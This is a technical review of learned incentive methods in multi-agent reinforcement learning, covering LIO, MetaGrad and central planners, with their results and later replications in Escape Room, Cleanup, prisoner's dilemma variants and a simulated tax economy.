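A co-player can also respond to an agent's behavior without learning anything, as in the reputation games of *The Reciprocity Gradient*.

Agents meet in pairs. One, the donor, chooses a contribution $a$ between 0 and 1, which costs it $ca$ and gives its partner $ba$, with $b$ larger than $c$. The partner then issues a rating $\sigma$ of the donor, also between 0 and 1, which joins the donor's record. Later donors base their contributions on a score $s$ computed from that record. Suppose agent $i$ contributes $a$ to one partner and later meets a donor $k$ with policy $\pi^k$. The shortest path from agent $i$'s parameters to what it receives from $k$ is

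$$\frac{d\pi^k(s^i)}{d\theta^i} = \frac{\partial \pi^k}{\partial s^i} \cdot \frac{\partial s^i}{\partial \sigma} \cdot \frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial a} \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta^i}$$

Longer paths pass through several agents' reputations, and automatic differentiation adds them all up in one backward pass per episode. The same pass trains the agent's own ratings of others, which can affect how generous those others are later. The other agents' policies stay fixed, so there is no learning update to differentiate through, as there is in LOLA and LIO. The formula therefore contains neither a learning rate nor an updated policy.

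Each agent fits its own models of the others' contributions and ratings to public observations and differentiates through those models, so it does not need access to the others' parameters. If the rules it models are not differentiable, the agent has to approximate them with smooth ones.

The experiments put one learner among co-players, usually two, that followed hand-written rules. In the hardest setting, one co-player gave more when its own and its partner's reputations were high, and the other never gave. The learner had to learn whom to help and how to rate others. It reached 99% of the reference payoff for full cooperation, both with direct access to the co-players' rules and with fitted models of them. Standard methods that estimate gradients without a model of the co-players reached 69% to 80%.

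Results were less consistent against co-players that followed Stern Judging, a rule that gives a bad rating to anyone who helps an agent with a bad reputation. With direct access, all five runs learned to help selectively and averaged 72% of the reference. With fitted models, 7 of 10 runs did so after 100 episodes of random play, which provided data on situations the learner would otherwise rarely meet. Without those episodes, one run in three succeeded.

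In another test, each agent met every other agent only once in each role per episode. The learner's payoff in the hardest setting fell from 99% to 79% of the reference, and the learner began to give everyone the same rating. Under this restriction, an agent could benefit from its own ratings only through third parties, and the gradient for the rating network was one-fifth as large.

All of these co-players kept the same rules throughout, so the experiments test whether an agent can find a good response to an established population. If the co-players were learning, the fitted models would go out of date, and the gradient would not include how the agent's behavior affects what the others learn next.

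## Does it work in experiments, and have later tests borne the results out?

In 2020, Yang and colleagues tested LIO with all the agents in a game learning at the same time. LIO agents came close to the best possible group return in both Escape Room (20 independent runs per version) and Cleanup (5 per map). Two later papers found limits to these results. Gemp and colleagues found that ordinary learners also do well on LIO's version of Cleanup, and Altmann and colleagues found that LIO agents cooperate less in the prisoner's dilemma when the payoffs change scale.

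### Escape Room

Yang and colleagues compared LIO agents with ordinary policy gradient learners, which had the same policy network but could not give rewards, and with two kinds of agents that could give rewards as actions. One kind could send each co-player either nothing or a fixed amount. The researchers tried amounts of 1.1, 1.5 and 2, all more than the 1 that a player loses by pulling the lever, and used 2 in the final runs. The other kind could send any amount between 0 and 2, chosen by adding random noise to a network's output and squeezing the result into that range.

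Both kinds of agent had the rewards they gave to others subtracted from their own. Like LIO agents, they chose these rewards after seeing all players' moves, so LIO had no advantage in information. Each method also had its own search over learning rates and exploration schedules.

The ordinary learners never found the cooperative solution, and either stayed at the start or went straight for the door. Two players who both walk to the closed door and wait there lose 1 each, for a joint return of -2. LIO agents approached the best joint returns of 9 in ER(2,1) and 8 in ER(3,2). A version of LIO in which givers estimate the recipients' policies also solved both games, but learned more slowly.

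The give-reward agents solved the game in some runs and failed in others. Yang and colleagues call this strong evidence that conventional reinforcement learning is not well suited to learning incentives, because the effect of giving a reward appears only in later episodes.

The failure of the ordinary learners is weak evidence that LIO's gradient matters, because a player loses 1 reward by pulling the lever whether or not anyone leaves, and these learners receive no incentives to offset the loss. The give-reward agents are a better comparison, but they differed from LIO in more than their learning method. Every incentive they gave reduced the reward that trained their policies, whereas the penalty for giving incentives had much less influence on LIO's incentive function. Yang and colleagues did not test give-reward agents without this penalty. Removing it would still give the agents no signal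 about which incentives work, so LIO's gradient probably accounts for at least part of the difference.

Give-reward actions also scale poorly to larger groups. An agent that chooses separately whether to reward each co-player has 6 combinations of move and rewards in ER(2,1), 12 in ER(3,2) and 48 in ER(5,3). LIO's incentive network needs only one more output for each extra player.

### Who paid whom in Escape Room

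After training, Yang and colleagues classified each agent as a cooperator if its final policy favored the lever and a winner if it favored the door. They then used the training data to measure the incentives each type had received for each of the three moves.

Cooperators received incentives for pulling the lever and almost none for other moves. By the end of training, they gave winners almost nothing. Yang and colleagues explain that the cooperators had learned to avoid the penalty for giving incentives that brought them no benefit. In one run of ER(2,1), the winner also stopped giving incentives in some episodes, probably because pulling the lever was already a strong enough habit for the cooperator.

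A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted Yang and colleagues' paper, noticed that the plot for ER(3,2) contradicted the text by showing winners receiving about as much as cooperators for pulling the lever. Such rewards would make sense early in training, because every player gains when others pull the lever and so can benefit from rewarding anyone who does, including a player that later settles on the door. Once a winner rarely pulls the lever, the others also get little new experience from which to adjust this reward.

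The same reviewer suspected that the two roles emerge because paying is costly, and that cheaper payments would make the roles less distinct and lower the group's return. The reviewer asked for a systematic comparison of cost weights, but the published paper has none, so this explanation remains untested.

### Larger groups

Another reviewer objected that the submitted paper's experiments had at most three agents, and asked for tests with five, seven or ten. The reviewer raised the paper's score after Yang and colleagues replied with additional experiments. The published paper includes the ER(5,3) test, in which LIO reached the best joint return.

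This result shows that several givers can learn to reward several recipients at once, but five-player Escape Room is a simple game. Each player has three moves, sees everyone's position, and needs a reward of just over 1 to pull the lever. The reviewer had also suggested testing five or seven agents in Cleanup, where agents must navigate a map, but the published Cleanup experiments have two. Dong and colleagues later found LIO less effective in Cleanup with more than three agents.

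### Cleanup and the division of labor

Yang and colleagues used two Cleanup maps:

| Setting | 7 by 7 map | 10 by 10 map |
|---|---|---|
| Apple respawn probability | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Waste level at which apples stop growing | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability of new waste | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steps per episode | 50 | 50 |

The larger map is much harder. At a waste level of 0.3, for example, the respawn probability is 0.25 on the small map but 0.075 on the large one.

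The comparison agents included ordinary actor-critic learners, versions of them with fixed or adjustable give-reward actions, and inequity-averse agents, which follow the method of Hughes and colleagues. In this experiment, an inequity-averse agent lost some reward whenever it had recently done better than its co-player, but not when it had done worse.

On both maps, LIO agents collected significantly more apples than the ordinary and inequity-averse agents and approached the upper bound set by the centralized controller. One LIO agent stayed at the river to clean, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The ordinary actor-critic agents also learned to clean, but they then competed for the apples, which reduced the group's harvest.

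On the 10 by 10 map, Yang and colleagues recorded the incentive rewards each agent received when it stood in the river, fired the cleaning beam or cleared waste. By the end of training, these rewards went only from harvesters to cleaners. The cleaner depends on them because it collects almost no apples itself. LIO's measure of success is the group's total apples, which does not reflect how unevenly the agents share them.

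Other ways of producing cooperation can lead to a more even split. In five-player Cleanup, Gemp and colleagues found that agents trained directly on the group's total reward always settled into two cleaners and three harvesters. Agents trained with D3C, the team's reward-sharing method, took turns cleaning and harvesting instead, and every agent had a positive return.

### The test against scripted cleaners

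Yang and colleagues measured the incentives a harvester gave to three scripted agents. One moved about in the river without cleaning, another cleaned waste, and the third fired its cleaning beam but missed the waste. Each measurement covered 20 episodes.

On the 7 by 7 map, the harvester at first gave much larger rewards for hitting waste than for missing it. This explains how its real partner learned to clean, since rewarding every use of the beam could have taught the partner to fire at clean water. Late in training, the harvester rewarded misses as well.

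The distinction is subtle for the network because its inputs show who fired the beam but not whether it hit anything. It has to infer from its image of the map whether the beam, which is five cells long and three wide, will reach any waste.

A third NeurIPS reviewer asked Yang and colleagues to explain, or at least speculate about, why the harvester began rewarding misses. In the published paper, they attribute the change to the lack of misses late in training. They did not rerun Cleanup with more exploration, which would have tested this explanation directly.

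The loss did little harm in training because the cleaner had already learned to aim. It could matter if the harvester got a new partner that had not, since the harvester would then reward useless shots. Around episode 30,000 on the 7 by 7 map, one recipient that had cleaned consistently stopped for a while. Yang and colleagues say that agents never stop exploring, so an agent can drift away from a good habit if it is rewarded for the wrong actions.

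### Ordinary learners on the same map

Gemp and colleagues tested A2C, a standard actor-critic method, on LIO's version of Cleanup. Their A2C agents did well without any payments, the opposite of the earlier result for ordinary learners. D3C agents also came near the optimum. Gemp and colleagues did not run LIO, because it needs access to the other agents' policies and their software trains each agent separately. Instead, they compared the final level of their learning curves with LIO's published curve for the 10 by 10 map, where LIO also appears to approach the maximum. They concluded that this environment does not distinguish LIO from D3C.

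Yang and colleagues had simplified the game in several ways:

- Two agents play instead of five.
- Each agent sees the whole map.
- Agents cannot turn, and always face the same way.
- Agents have no tagging beam, which in the original game removes another agent from play for a while.
- Apples grow back quickly.

Researchers disagree about how this affects the difficulty. Yang and colleagues argue that the fixed orientation makes the dilemma harder. Gemp and colleagues call this a very restricted version of the game and point to its high apple growth. Both can be right, since the fixed orientation means agents give up more to make a cleaning trip, while the small map and fast-growing apples make the trip more worthwhile.

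The number of players also affects the strength of the dilemma. If all agents harvest equally well, an agent that cleans the river and then returns to the apples gets about half of the extra apples with two players, but only about a fifth with five. A selfish agent on the small map may therefore have a good reason to clean. Hughes and colleagues had checked that the five-player game is a social dilemma, but Yang and colleagues did not check this for their maps. Yang and colleagues' actor-critic agents also cleaned, then lost out by competing for apples, which suggests a weaker dilemma. In Escape Room, by contrast, no amount of skill can make pulling the lever worthwhile without a reward from another agent.

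The learners also differed. The table compares the ordinary agents in the two papers:

| Setting | Yang and colleagues | Gemp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy optimizer | plain gradient steps | RMSProp, which rescales each step |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Basis of each policy update | one reward and the critic's estimate for the next state | up to 100 steps of play |
| Entropy bonus | 0.1 | 0.003 |
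| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Tuning | separate search for each method | default values, no search |

The entropy bonus rewards an agent for keeping its choices unpredictable, which helps exploration but makes it harder to settle on an efficient routine. It was about 33 times larger in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Their agents also acted at random 5% of the time, even late in training. Learning from longer stretches of play should also help, because the benefit of cleaning arrives several steps later, once apples have grown and the agent has walked back to them. Gemp and colleagues don't identify which difference mattered, so these are only likely explanations.

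LIO's agents had the same actor-critic learner and entropy bonus as the ordinary agents in their experiment, so the comparison still supports the claim that learned payments helped that learner. It doesn't support the broader claim that self-interested agents need payments to do well on this map. Running LIO with the stronger A2C learner would show whether payments also help it, but neither paper includes that test.

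Gemp and colleagues' result also weakens an indirect comparison in Yang and colleagues' appendix. The NeurIPS reviewer who wanted larger groups also asked for a comparison with Social Influence, which rewards agents for affecting what others do. On the original five-player Cleanup, inequity-averse agents scored about 250 after 160 million steps, and Social Influence agents scored 200 after 300 million. Because LIO beat inequity aversion on the small maps, Yang and colleagues infer that LIO compares favorably with Social Influence. But a ranking on a two-player map where plain A2C does well may not hold in the five-player game. Inequity aversion also depends on comparing an agent's reward with its co-players', so its effect can change with the number of players.

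### Payoffs on a different scale

Altmann and colleagues reran LIO in 2026 as a comparison for their own method, DRIVE. LIO reached high cooperation under the original prisoner's dilemma payoffs, which was a fairly independent check on the 2020 result. The rerun lasted 6 million rounds, 20 times as many as the original experiment. Its recipients normalized their returns before each update by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. It also put a weight of 0.001 on the cost of paying, where Yang and colleagues had used zero.

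Altmann and colleagues then multiplied all the payoffs by the same factor, and LIO's cooperation deteriorated. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the dilemma, because defection still beats cooperation against either move, and both players still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Normalization also protects an ordinary learner from the change, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor. It can't cancel the factor for a LIO recipient, whose total reward is the sum of a payoff that has grown and an incentive that has not.

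If $s$ is the factor that multiplies the payoffs, cooperating costs a player $s$ and becomes the better choice only if

$$e_C - e_D > s$$

where $e_C$ and $e_D$ are the payments for cooperating and defecting. With payments capped at 3 and never negative, no incentive function can make cooperation worthwhile once $s$ reaches 3. With $s = 10$, for example, a recipient that gets the maximum payment for every cooperative move still loses 7 each time compared with defecting.

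In further tests, Altmann and colleagues changed the rewards during training, which lasted 4,000 epochs of ten episodes each. Applying the threshold to the prisoner's dilemma shows which of these changes the cap can explain:

| Change in payoffs | Factor $s$ during training | Can a payment of 3 outweigh the cost of cooperating? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear increase | rises from 1 to 5 | only until epoch 2,000 |
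| Stepwise increase | rises from 10 to 13 | never |
| Exponential decay | falls from 1 to about 0.02 | always |
| Damped cosine | swings between zero and a shrinking peak | always |

LIO's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell significantly under these changes. The cap explains the fall under the two schedules that increase the payoffs, but not under the other two, where the payoffs shrink and a small payment would be enough.

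The cost of paying may explain the rest. An extra cooperative move by the recipient is worth $2s$ to the giver, so the giver has less reason to pay as the payoffs shrink. Altmann and colleagues kept the cost weight at 0.001 throughout, so by the end of the exponential decay the cost weighed about 55 times as much relative to the benefit as at the start. LIO was especially sensitive to the damped cosine schedule, which brings $s$ to zero or very close to it three times, around epochs 785, 2,360 and 3,930. At those points the giver gains little or nothing from cooperation, and the incentive function is trained almost entirely by the cost term, which always lowers payments.

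The gradient itself does not cause the problem, because if the cap and the payments were multiplied by $s$ too, the exact update formulas for the prisoner's dilemma would be the same apart from the learning rates. A designer who knew $s$ could therefore choose suitable settings in advance. Altmann and colleagues object that retuning is impractical when the rewards change while the agents are learning, for instance because a sensor wears out or demand shifts.

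### LIO in larger games

Altmann and colleagues also compared the methods in three larger games without any change in rewards, again running each method 20 times. Coin-2 is the two-player Coin Game, and Coin-4 extends it to four players. Harvest-12 is a version of Harvest with twelve agents, which can tag one another out of the game for 25 steps.

LIO did worse than both DRIVE and the token-exchange method MATE in all three games. In Coin-2, LIO also collected a smaller share of coins of its own color than POLA, a refinement of LOLA, according to results that Altmann and colleagues took from an earlier paper. LIO's success in the small prisoner's dilemma therefore did not fully carry over to a spatial game with the same kind of incentives.

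The cap probably wasn't the obstacle in Coin-2, since an agent that leaves a co-player's coin gives up a reward of 1 and the cap was 2. But rewarding the right actions is harder than in the prisoner's dilemma, where the giver has to reward a single action. In Coin-2, it has to reward the many moves that leave its coins alone and withhold the reward from the one move that takes a coin, which changes with the positions of the agents and the coin.

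LIO's cap on payments may well have been too low in Harvest-12. Altmann and colleagues set the cap in each game to the highest penalty an agent could face. For Harvest they used 0.25, the total time penalty for an agent tagged out for 25 steps at 0.01 per step. But each apple is worth 1, so an agent that holds back to let apples regrow gives up far more than 0.25. Yang and colleagues had chosen their caps to cover lost opportunities as well as penalties.

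In Altmann and colleagues' figures for a two-player Harvest, an agent that tagged the other and harvested everything earned about 0.9 per step against a cooperator, compared with about 0.3 if it cooperated too. It would therefore need incentives of about 0.6 per step to be better off cooperating, which is more than twice the cap. In the twelve-player game, several agents could make up the difference together, but they would all have to learn to reward the same agent at the same time.

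Changing the rewards during training lowered LIO's cooperation in Coin-2 and Harvest-12 as well. In Coin-4, none of the four schedules had much effect. LIO already lagged behind DRIVE and MATE in that game, so it may have had less cooperation to lose.

It is also uncertain how well LIO was tuned for these games. Altmann and colleagues used tests on the prisoner's dilemma and Coin-2 to choose the settings shared by all the methods, then kept them unchanged for Coin-4 and Harvest-12. They specify LIO's payment cap and cost weight but no exploration floor, which Yang and colleagues had raised to 0.3 for the three-player Escape Room. Rerunning Harvest-12 with more exploration and a payment cap above the value of an apple would show whether the method is weak or the settings were poorly chosen.

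## Can the same gradient serve a central designer, other learners and longer horizons?

LIO's gradient builds on two single-agent methods from 2018. One is the meta-gradient reinforcement learning of Xu and colleagues. In the other, Zheng, Oh and Singh used the gradient to learn an intrinsic reward, an extra reward that a designer adds to the environment's reward to help one agent learn. The agent updates its policy on the sum of the two rewards, and the gradient then adjusts the intrinsic reward based on how well the updated policy does on the environment's reward alone. With several self-interested agents in place of one, the designer becomes a central designer, which rewards every agent in a game and aims for a good result for the group. Having a single designer also removes the question of which agent should give the rewards.

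### A planner that anticipates the next update

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, built a central designer two years before LIO. It stands outside the game, observes what the players do, and gives each one a reward or a fine. It aims to maximize $V$, the total of the players' extrinsic returns.

Let $V_i$ be player $i$'s expected extrinsic return, $V_i^p$ the expected payments to that player, and $\theta_p$ the designer's parameters. Each player takes an ordinary gradient step with learning rate $\beta_i$:

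$$\Delta\theta_i = \beta_i \nabla_{\theta_i}\big(V_i + V_i^p\big)$$

The designer maximizes the total after all players have taken this step. With the same first-order approximation as in LOLA, the total is $V + \sum_i (\Delta\theta_i)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_i} V$. Only the payments $V_i^p$ depend on $\theta_p$, so the gradient is

$$\sum_i \beta_i \big(\nabla_{\theta_p}\nabla_{\theta_i} V_i^p\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_i} V$$

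The first factor is the effect of the payments on player $i$'s next update, and the second is the effect of that player's policy on the group. LIO multiplies the same two quantities but measures the second in a new episode, after the players have updated. Baumann and colleagues' designer uses the players' current policies for both.

They tested it on three games with two players and one round. Mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays 1 in all three games, which differ only in the payoffs when one player cooperates and the other defects. Each player has a single parameter that sets its probability of cooperating through a sigmoid, starting at 0.25. The designer can give or take up to 3, and its objective includes a small cost for payments, with a weight of 0.0002. The table shows how often both players cooperated, averaged over ten runs:

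| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a lone defector | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Payoff to a lone cooperator | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| No designer, after 4,000 episodes | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the designer, after 4,000 episodes | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 episodes after switching it off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the designer first learns to reward cooperation and later replaces the rewards with fines for defection. The exact formula shows why. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so the group gains 2. One more unit of reward for cooperating improves the group's next total by $2\beta\,[p(1-p)]^2$, where $p$ is the player's probability of cooperating and $\beta$ is the learning rate. With $\beta = 0.01$ and $p = 0.25$, the improvement is about 0.0007 and the extra unit costs at most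 0.00005. At $p = 0.99$, the improvement is only 0.000002 and the extra unit costs about 0.0001. The reward therefore grows while cooperation is rare and shrinks when it is common. A fine of 1.1 for defecting then costs far less than a reward of 1.1 for cooperating, because the designer almost never has to impose it. LIO's givers can't switch to fines because they can't pay negative amounts.

### Where cooperation outlasted the payments

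The last row of the table follows from the payoffs. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so temporary payments are enough, as in Wang and colleagues' results on gifts. In the prisoner's dilemma it is not, and the players returned to defection. In Chicken, a player does better by defecting if the other cooperates, but neither wants both to defect. Cooperation fell by very different amounts across runs, yet the total payoff stayed at 5.73 out of a possible 6, because one defector and one cooperator still get 5.5 between them.

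Baumann and colleagues also tested a designer that could only move reward from one player to the other. In principle, this is sufficient in all three games. If the designer takes more than 1 from a lone defector and gives it to the lone cooperator, cooperating becomes the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt. In Chicken, 0.5 is enough. Mutual cooperation reached 98.9% in Chicken and 91.4% in the prisoner's dilemma, but only 69.2% in the Stag Hunt, with a standard deviation of 45 points. The Stag Hunt figures are consistent with seven runs close to 99% and three close to zero. Baumann and colleagues suggest that in the Stag Hunt the designer needs to make mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less so, which redistribution can't do.

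These results all rely on exact gradients. When the designer estimated the gradients from sampled play, mutual cooperation fell to 61% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52% in Chicken, and the designer gave out four to eleven times as much reward per round. Cooperation was nearly unaffected only in the Stag Hunt, at 96%.

A ten-player version also produced cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but a game with movement and changing states proved much harder. The master's thesis *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) tested the planner in the Coin Game on a 3 by 3 grid. The planner could use the learners' own value estimates and give up to 1 in reward per step. In five runs of 250,000 episodes, the group's reward was usually somewhat above zero, which is what agents get by taking every coin, but no run reached full cooperation. In one run, one of the two learners ended up with a reward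 far below zero. Baumann suggests that the planner may have rewarded picking up coins of any color, and describes the training as brittle.

### MetaGrad's objective and update

MetaGrad, which Yang and colleagues published in 2022, is the central counterpart of LIO. All the agents are ordinary learners, so none of them has to run LIO. Their rewards only have to depend on the designer's incentive in a way that the designer can differentiate. (The designer also uses the agents' policy parameters and gradients, although Yang and colleagues say that it could fit models to the agents' behavior instead.)

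The problem has two levels:

$$\max_\eta\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\big(\gamma^t R^{\mathrm{ID}}_t - \psi_t\big)\Big] \quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta^i = \arg\max_{\theta^i} J^i(\theta;\eta)\ \text{ for every agent } i$$

Here $\eta$ stands for the parameters of the designer's incentive function, $R^{\mathrm{ID}}$ is a measure of the group's welfare, $\psi$ is the cost of the incentives, and $J^i$ is agent $i$'s expected return including them. As in LIO, the agents don't have to finish learning before the designer adjusts $\eta$. They take $M$ policy updates with $\eta$ fixed:

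$$\hat\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_{j=0}^{M-1} \Delta\theta_j(\eta)$$

The designer then differentiates through all $M$ updates. Write $D_j$ for the derivative of the agents' parameters after $j$ updates with respect to $\eta$. It starts at $D_0 = 0$ and follows

$$D_{j+1} = \Big(I + \frac{\partial \Delta\theta_j}{\partial\theta_j}\Big) D_j + \frac{\partial \Delta\theta_j}{\partial \eta}$$

With $M = 1$, only the last term remains, which is the derivative LIO uses. From the second update on, the bracket introduces second derivatives of the agents' policies, because the first update changes where the second one starts. The software must also keep a record of every update until the designer has finished its own update.

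Yang and colleagues also changed LIO's procedure so that the agents learn from the same episode that evaluates their last update. As a result, 1,000 iterations take 1,001 episodes instead of 2,000. The designer still evaluates its incentives on data from the updated policies.

Second, the designer can use the objective of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method that keeps each policy update small. PPO takes the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and stops rewarding a change once this ratio is more than a set distance from 1. It weights each action by an advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than a critic estimated. In MetaGrad, the probabilities are those of the agents' joint policy, the advantage comes from the designer's welfare measure, and the derivative is with respect to $\eta$. At the designer's first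 step on an episode the ratio is 1, so the limit has no effect and the gradient is the ordinary one with the advantage in place of the return. The limit matters only if the designer takes further steps on the same episode.

### Recipients that learn by Q-learning

In principle, the gradient works with any recipient whose update is differentiable. Yang and colleagues derive a version for agents that use Q-learning, which have no separate policy, only estimates $Q(o,a)$ of the actions' values. So that the designer can differentiate through the agents' choices, Yang and colleagues assume that an agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\kappa\, Q(o,a))$, where the constant $\kappa$ sets how strongly the agent prefers higher values.

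The agent reduces the squared difference between its estimate and a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If $\alpha$ is the learning rate, the derivative of one such update with respect to the incentive parameters is

$$\nabla_\eta \hat\theta = 2\alpha \sum_t \nabla_\theta Q(o_t,a_t)\, \big(\nabla_\eta r_t\big)^{\top}$$

This derivative contains only the reward $r_t$ at each step, whereas the policy gradient version contains the whole return. A payment at the fifth step therefore changes only the estimate for the fifth action. The earlier actions that led to it gain value over later updates, as the higher estimate spreads backwards. A designer that looks one update ahead would miss these gains, so it would probably need a larger $M$ for Q-learning agents than for policy gradient agents. Yang and colleagues report no experiments with Q-learning recipients.

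For a single agent, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) simplifies the gradient for an intrinsic reward until it no longer contains the gradient of the policy. The designer then needs only samples of the agent's behavior, so the agent can use any learning method.

### One update or the best response

Like LIO, MetaGrad replaces the agents' best responses with a few learning steps. Yang and colleagues defend this by comparing it to tuning the settings of a training run. Tuning goes through a sequence of settings, but only the result under the last one matters. They see no reason to think that training to the end under an intermediate setting gives the best direction for the next change.

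The argument is about speed and assumes that the designer keeps adjusting its incentives while the agents learn. A government that sets a tax schedule for years cares about what people do once they have adapted. Several methods from 2026 also focus on behavior after adaptation. Wei and colleagues, whose method replaces the agents' optimality with a constraint, also allow for recipients with several equally good policies and assume they pick the one the designer prefers. In the lever game, their designer could therefore offer exactly 1, while a designer for learning agents has to offer slightly more. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) defines the problem in terms of the equilibrium that agents reach and trains one designer for a whole family of games. *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026) avoids differentiating through the agents' responses and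 has the designer change its incentives more slowly than the agents learn.

### Escape Room and Cleanup

In Escape Room, MetaGrad's designer chooses one payment between 0 and 2 for each of the three moves, and pays it to any agent that makes that move. The network has three outputs however many agents there are. If $n$ agents play and $m$ of them have to pull the lever, the designer's best score is

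$$10(n-m) - m - m(1+\epsilon)$$

The last term is the cost of paying each lever-puller slightly more than 1. This gives about 26 for ER(5,2) and 40 for ER(10,5). MetaGrad converged to both values, with eight runs for each. In ER(2,1), it paid the lever-puller slightly more than 1 for most of training and eventually paid the other agent nothing.

Yang and colleagues mainly compared MetaGrad with a designer trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which did not reliably solve Escape Room with either fixed or adjustable payment amounts. They also ran Baumann's planner in ER(2,1), where it learned more slowly than MetaGrad. They stopped those runs after 6,000 episodes because training became unstable, which agrees with Baumann's experience in the Coin Game.

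In Cleanup, on the 7 by 7 map with two agents, MetaGrad came close to the score of a single controller for both agents over ten runs. Its designer rewarded one agent for cleaning while the other collected apples. Under the reinforcement-learning planner, the agents cleaned occasionally and competed for whatever apples appeared. Gemp and colleagues found that a stronger ordinary learner does well on a similar small map, so the gap between the designers may be partly due to weak agents.

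### An independent test

Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legislative Models*, tested MetaGrad against other designers in three games, with ten runs each. One was a seven-player Harvest in which the designer sets tax rates on apples. Another was a seven-player Clean Up in which cleaning costs an agent 1 and an apple is worth only 0.1. In the third, a five-player Escape Room, the lever that opens the door changes at random between episodes. MetaGrad did not converge in any of them. The table gives the designers' final scores:

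| Designer | Harvest | Clean Up | Escape Room with three levers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGrad | 16.5 | 16.4 | 2.5 |
| Reinforcement-learning planner | 44.7 | 43.9 | 23.5 |
| Simple trial and error ($\epsilon$-greedy bandit) | 44.0 | 38.2 | 24.0 |
| Language model (GPT-4o mini) | 46.4 | 35.6 | 25.3 |

The bandit keeps a running average of the score for each possible set of payments and usually picks the set with the highest average. The language model, which was current in 2024, receives a description of the game and the results of its earlier choices, then proposes the next payments.

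The comparison was unequal because Gasztowtt and colleagues let the other designers' agents train for several episodes after every change of payments, and in Harvest and Clean Up they reset those agents to the same pre-trained starting point each time. MetaGrad's agents got one episode of training and no resets, because differentiating through more episodes takes too much computation and memory and makes the gradient shrink. Gasztowtt and colleagues say they may have missed the right hyperparameters, although they searched over learning rates for both the designer and the agents.

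In Gasztowtt and colleagues' version of Escape Room, MetaGrad raised the payments for both the lever and the door to the maximum of 5. Both increases follow from the gradient, since the group earns more when more agents go through an open door. But an agent then got 4 at the lever, and either 4 at a closed door or 15 at an open one, so the payments canceled out and it had no reason to choose the lever. They found that MetaGrad also failed in the original Escape Room when paying had no cost. The cost therefore not only saves reward but also removes the door payment while leaving the lever payment in place. With a fixed lever and a carefully tuned cost, MetaGrad solved their version too. When they let the lever change again, every cost setting they tried drove all payments to zero before the designer had learned which lever to pay for.

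In Clean Up, the designer initially paid about 1.5 each for harvesting, cleaning and any other action. An agent then got 1.6 for picking an apple, 1.5 for standing still and 0.5 for cleaning, and the agents stopped moving. Once nobody collected apples, the welfare measure stayed the same whatever the designer changed, so the gradient carried almost no information. The reinforcement-learning planner settled on payments of roughly 0.5 for harvesting, 2.75 for cleaning and 0.05 for other actions.

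Gasztowtt and colleagues also replaced MetaGrad's incentive network in the original Escape Room with a few payment values trained directly. Performance did not drop, so the game doesn't test whether a designer can adapt its payments to the situation.

### Taxes in a simulated economy

MetaGrad's largest test was Gather-Trade-Build, a simulated economy from the AI Economist, a 2020 system for learning tax policy. Agents with different skills collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. An episode has 100 steps and ten tax periods. At the start of each period, the designer sets tax rates for seven income brackets. All the tax collected is shared equally among the agents. The designer's score is productivity (the total number of coins) times an equality index between 0 and 1, summed over time.

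The same gradient applies when the designer sets taxes instead of adding rewards. The tax brackets start at 0, 10, 39 and 84 coins and so on. An agent that earns 20 coins pays the first rate on ten coins and the second rate on the other ten, so the derivative of its tax with respect to each of those rates is 10. With four agents, raising one of these rates by 0.1 takes one more coin from the agent and returns a quarter of that coin to it. The agent's reward is the change in its utility, which rises with coins at a diminishing rate and falls with labor. The designer's software has to repeat the whole calculation from tax rate to reward in order to differentiate it.

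Yang and colleagues compared MetaGrad with fixed US federal tax rates and with their own version of the AI Economist, which uses a reinforcement-learning planner, over four runs each. When all agents started untrained, MetaGrad reached the highest welfare. Compared with the US rates, it taxed the lowest bracket much more and the next bracket less, and it did not set notably higher rates at the top. Equality was lower than under the US rates, but agents traded and built more. Lower-skilled agents also had higher incomes, both before and after redistribution, because they sold more to skilled builders.

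The result was less clear when the agents had first learned without taxes, as in the AI Economist's training procedure. MetaGrad still beat the planner, and it beat the US rates in three of the four runs. In the fourth, welfare dropped abruptly around episode 150,000. The planner finished below the US rates, contrary to the original AI Economist results. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the sudden introduction of taxes and to extra settings that are hard to tune. Their map was also smaller than the original, with 15 by 15 cells instead of 25 by 25. Four runs of a reconstructed system are limited evidence about which designer is better.

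Gasztowtt and colleagues later found that the AI Economist's planner did equally well in this economy when they replaced its observations with constant values. Fixed tax rates may therefore be enough. If so, a designer that finds good constant rates has an advantage in this test.

### The early peak

In the runs with pre-trained agents, MetaGrad's welfare rose sharply, collapsed, and recovered slowly. In one run that Yang and colleagues examined in detail, welfare peaked at episode 1,300, although the agents earned less before redistribution than they did at episode 100,000. High taxes on the skilled agents had made incomes almost equal. Those agents then learned that earning more was hardly worth the effort, and productivity fell to its lowest level near episode 8,900. The designer changed its tax rates, and productivity recovered from episode 25,000 to 100,000 while equality stayed about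 the same.

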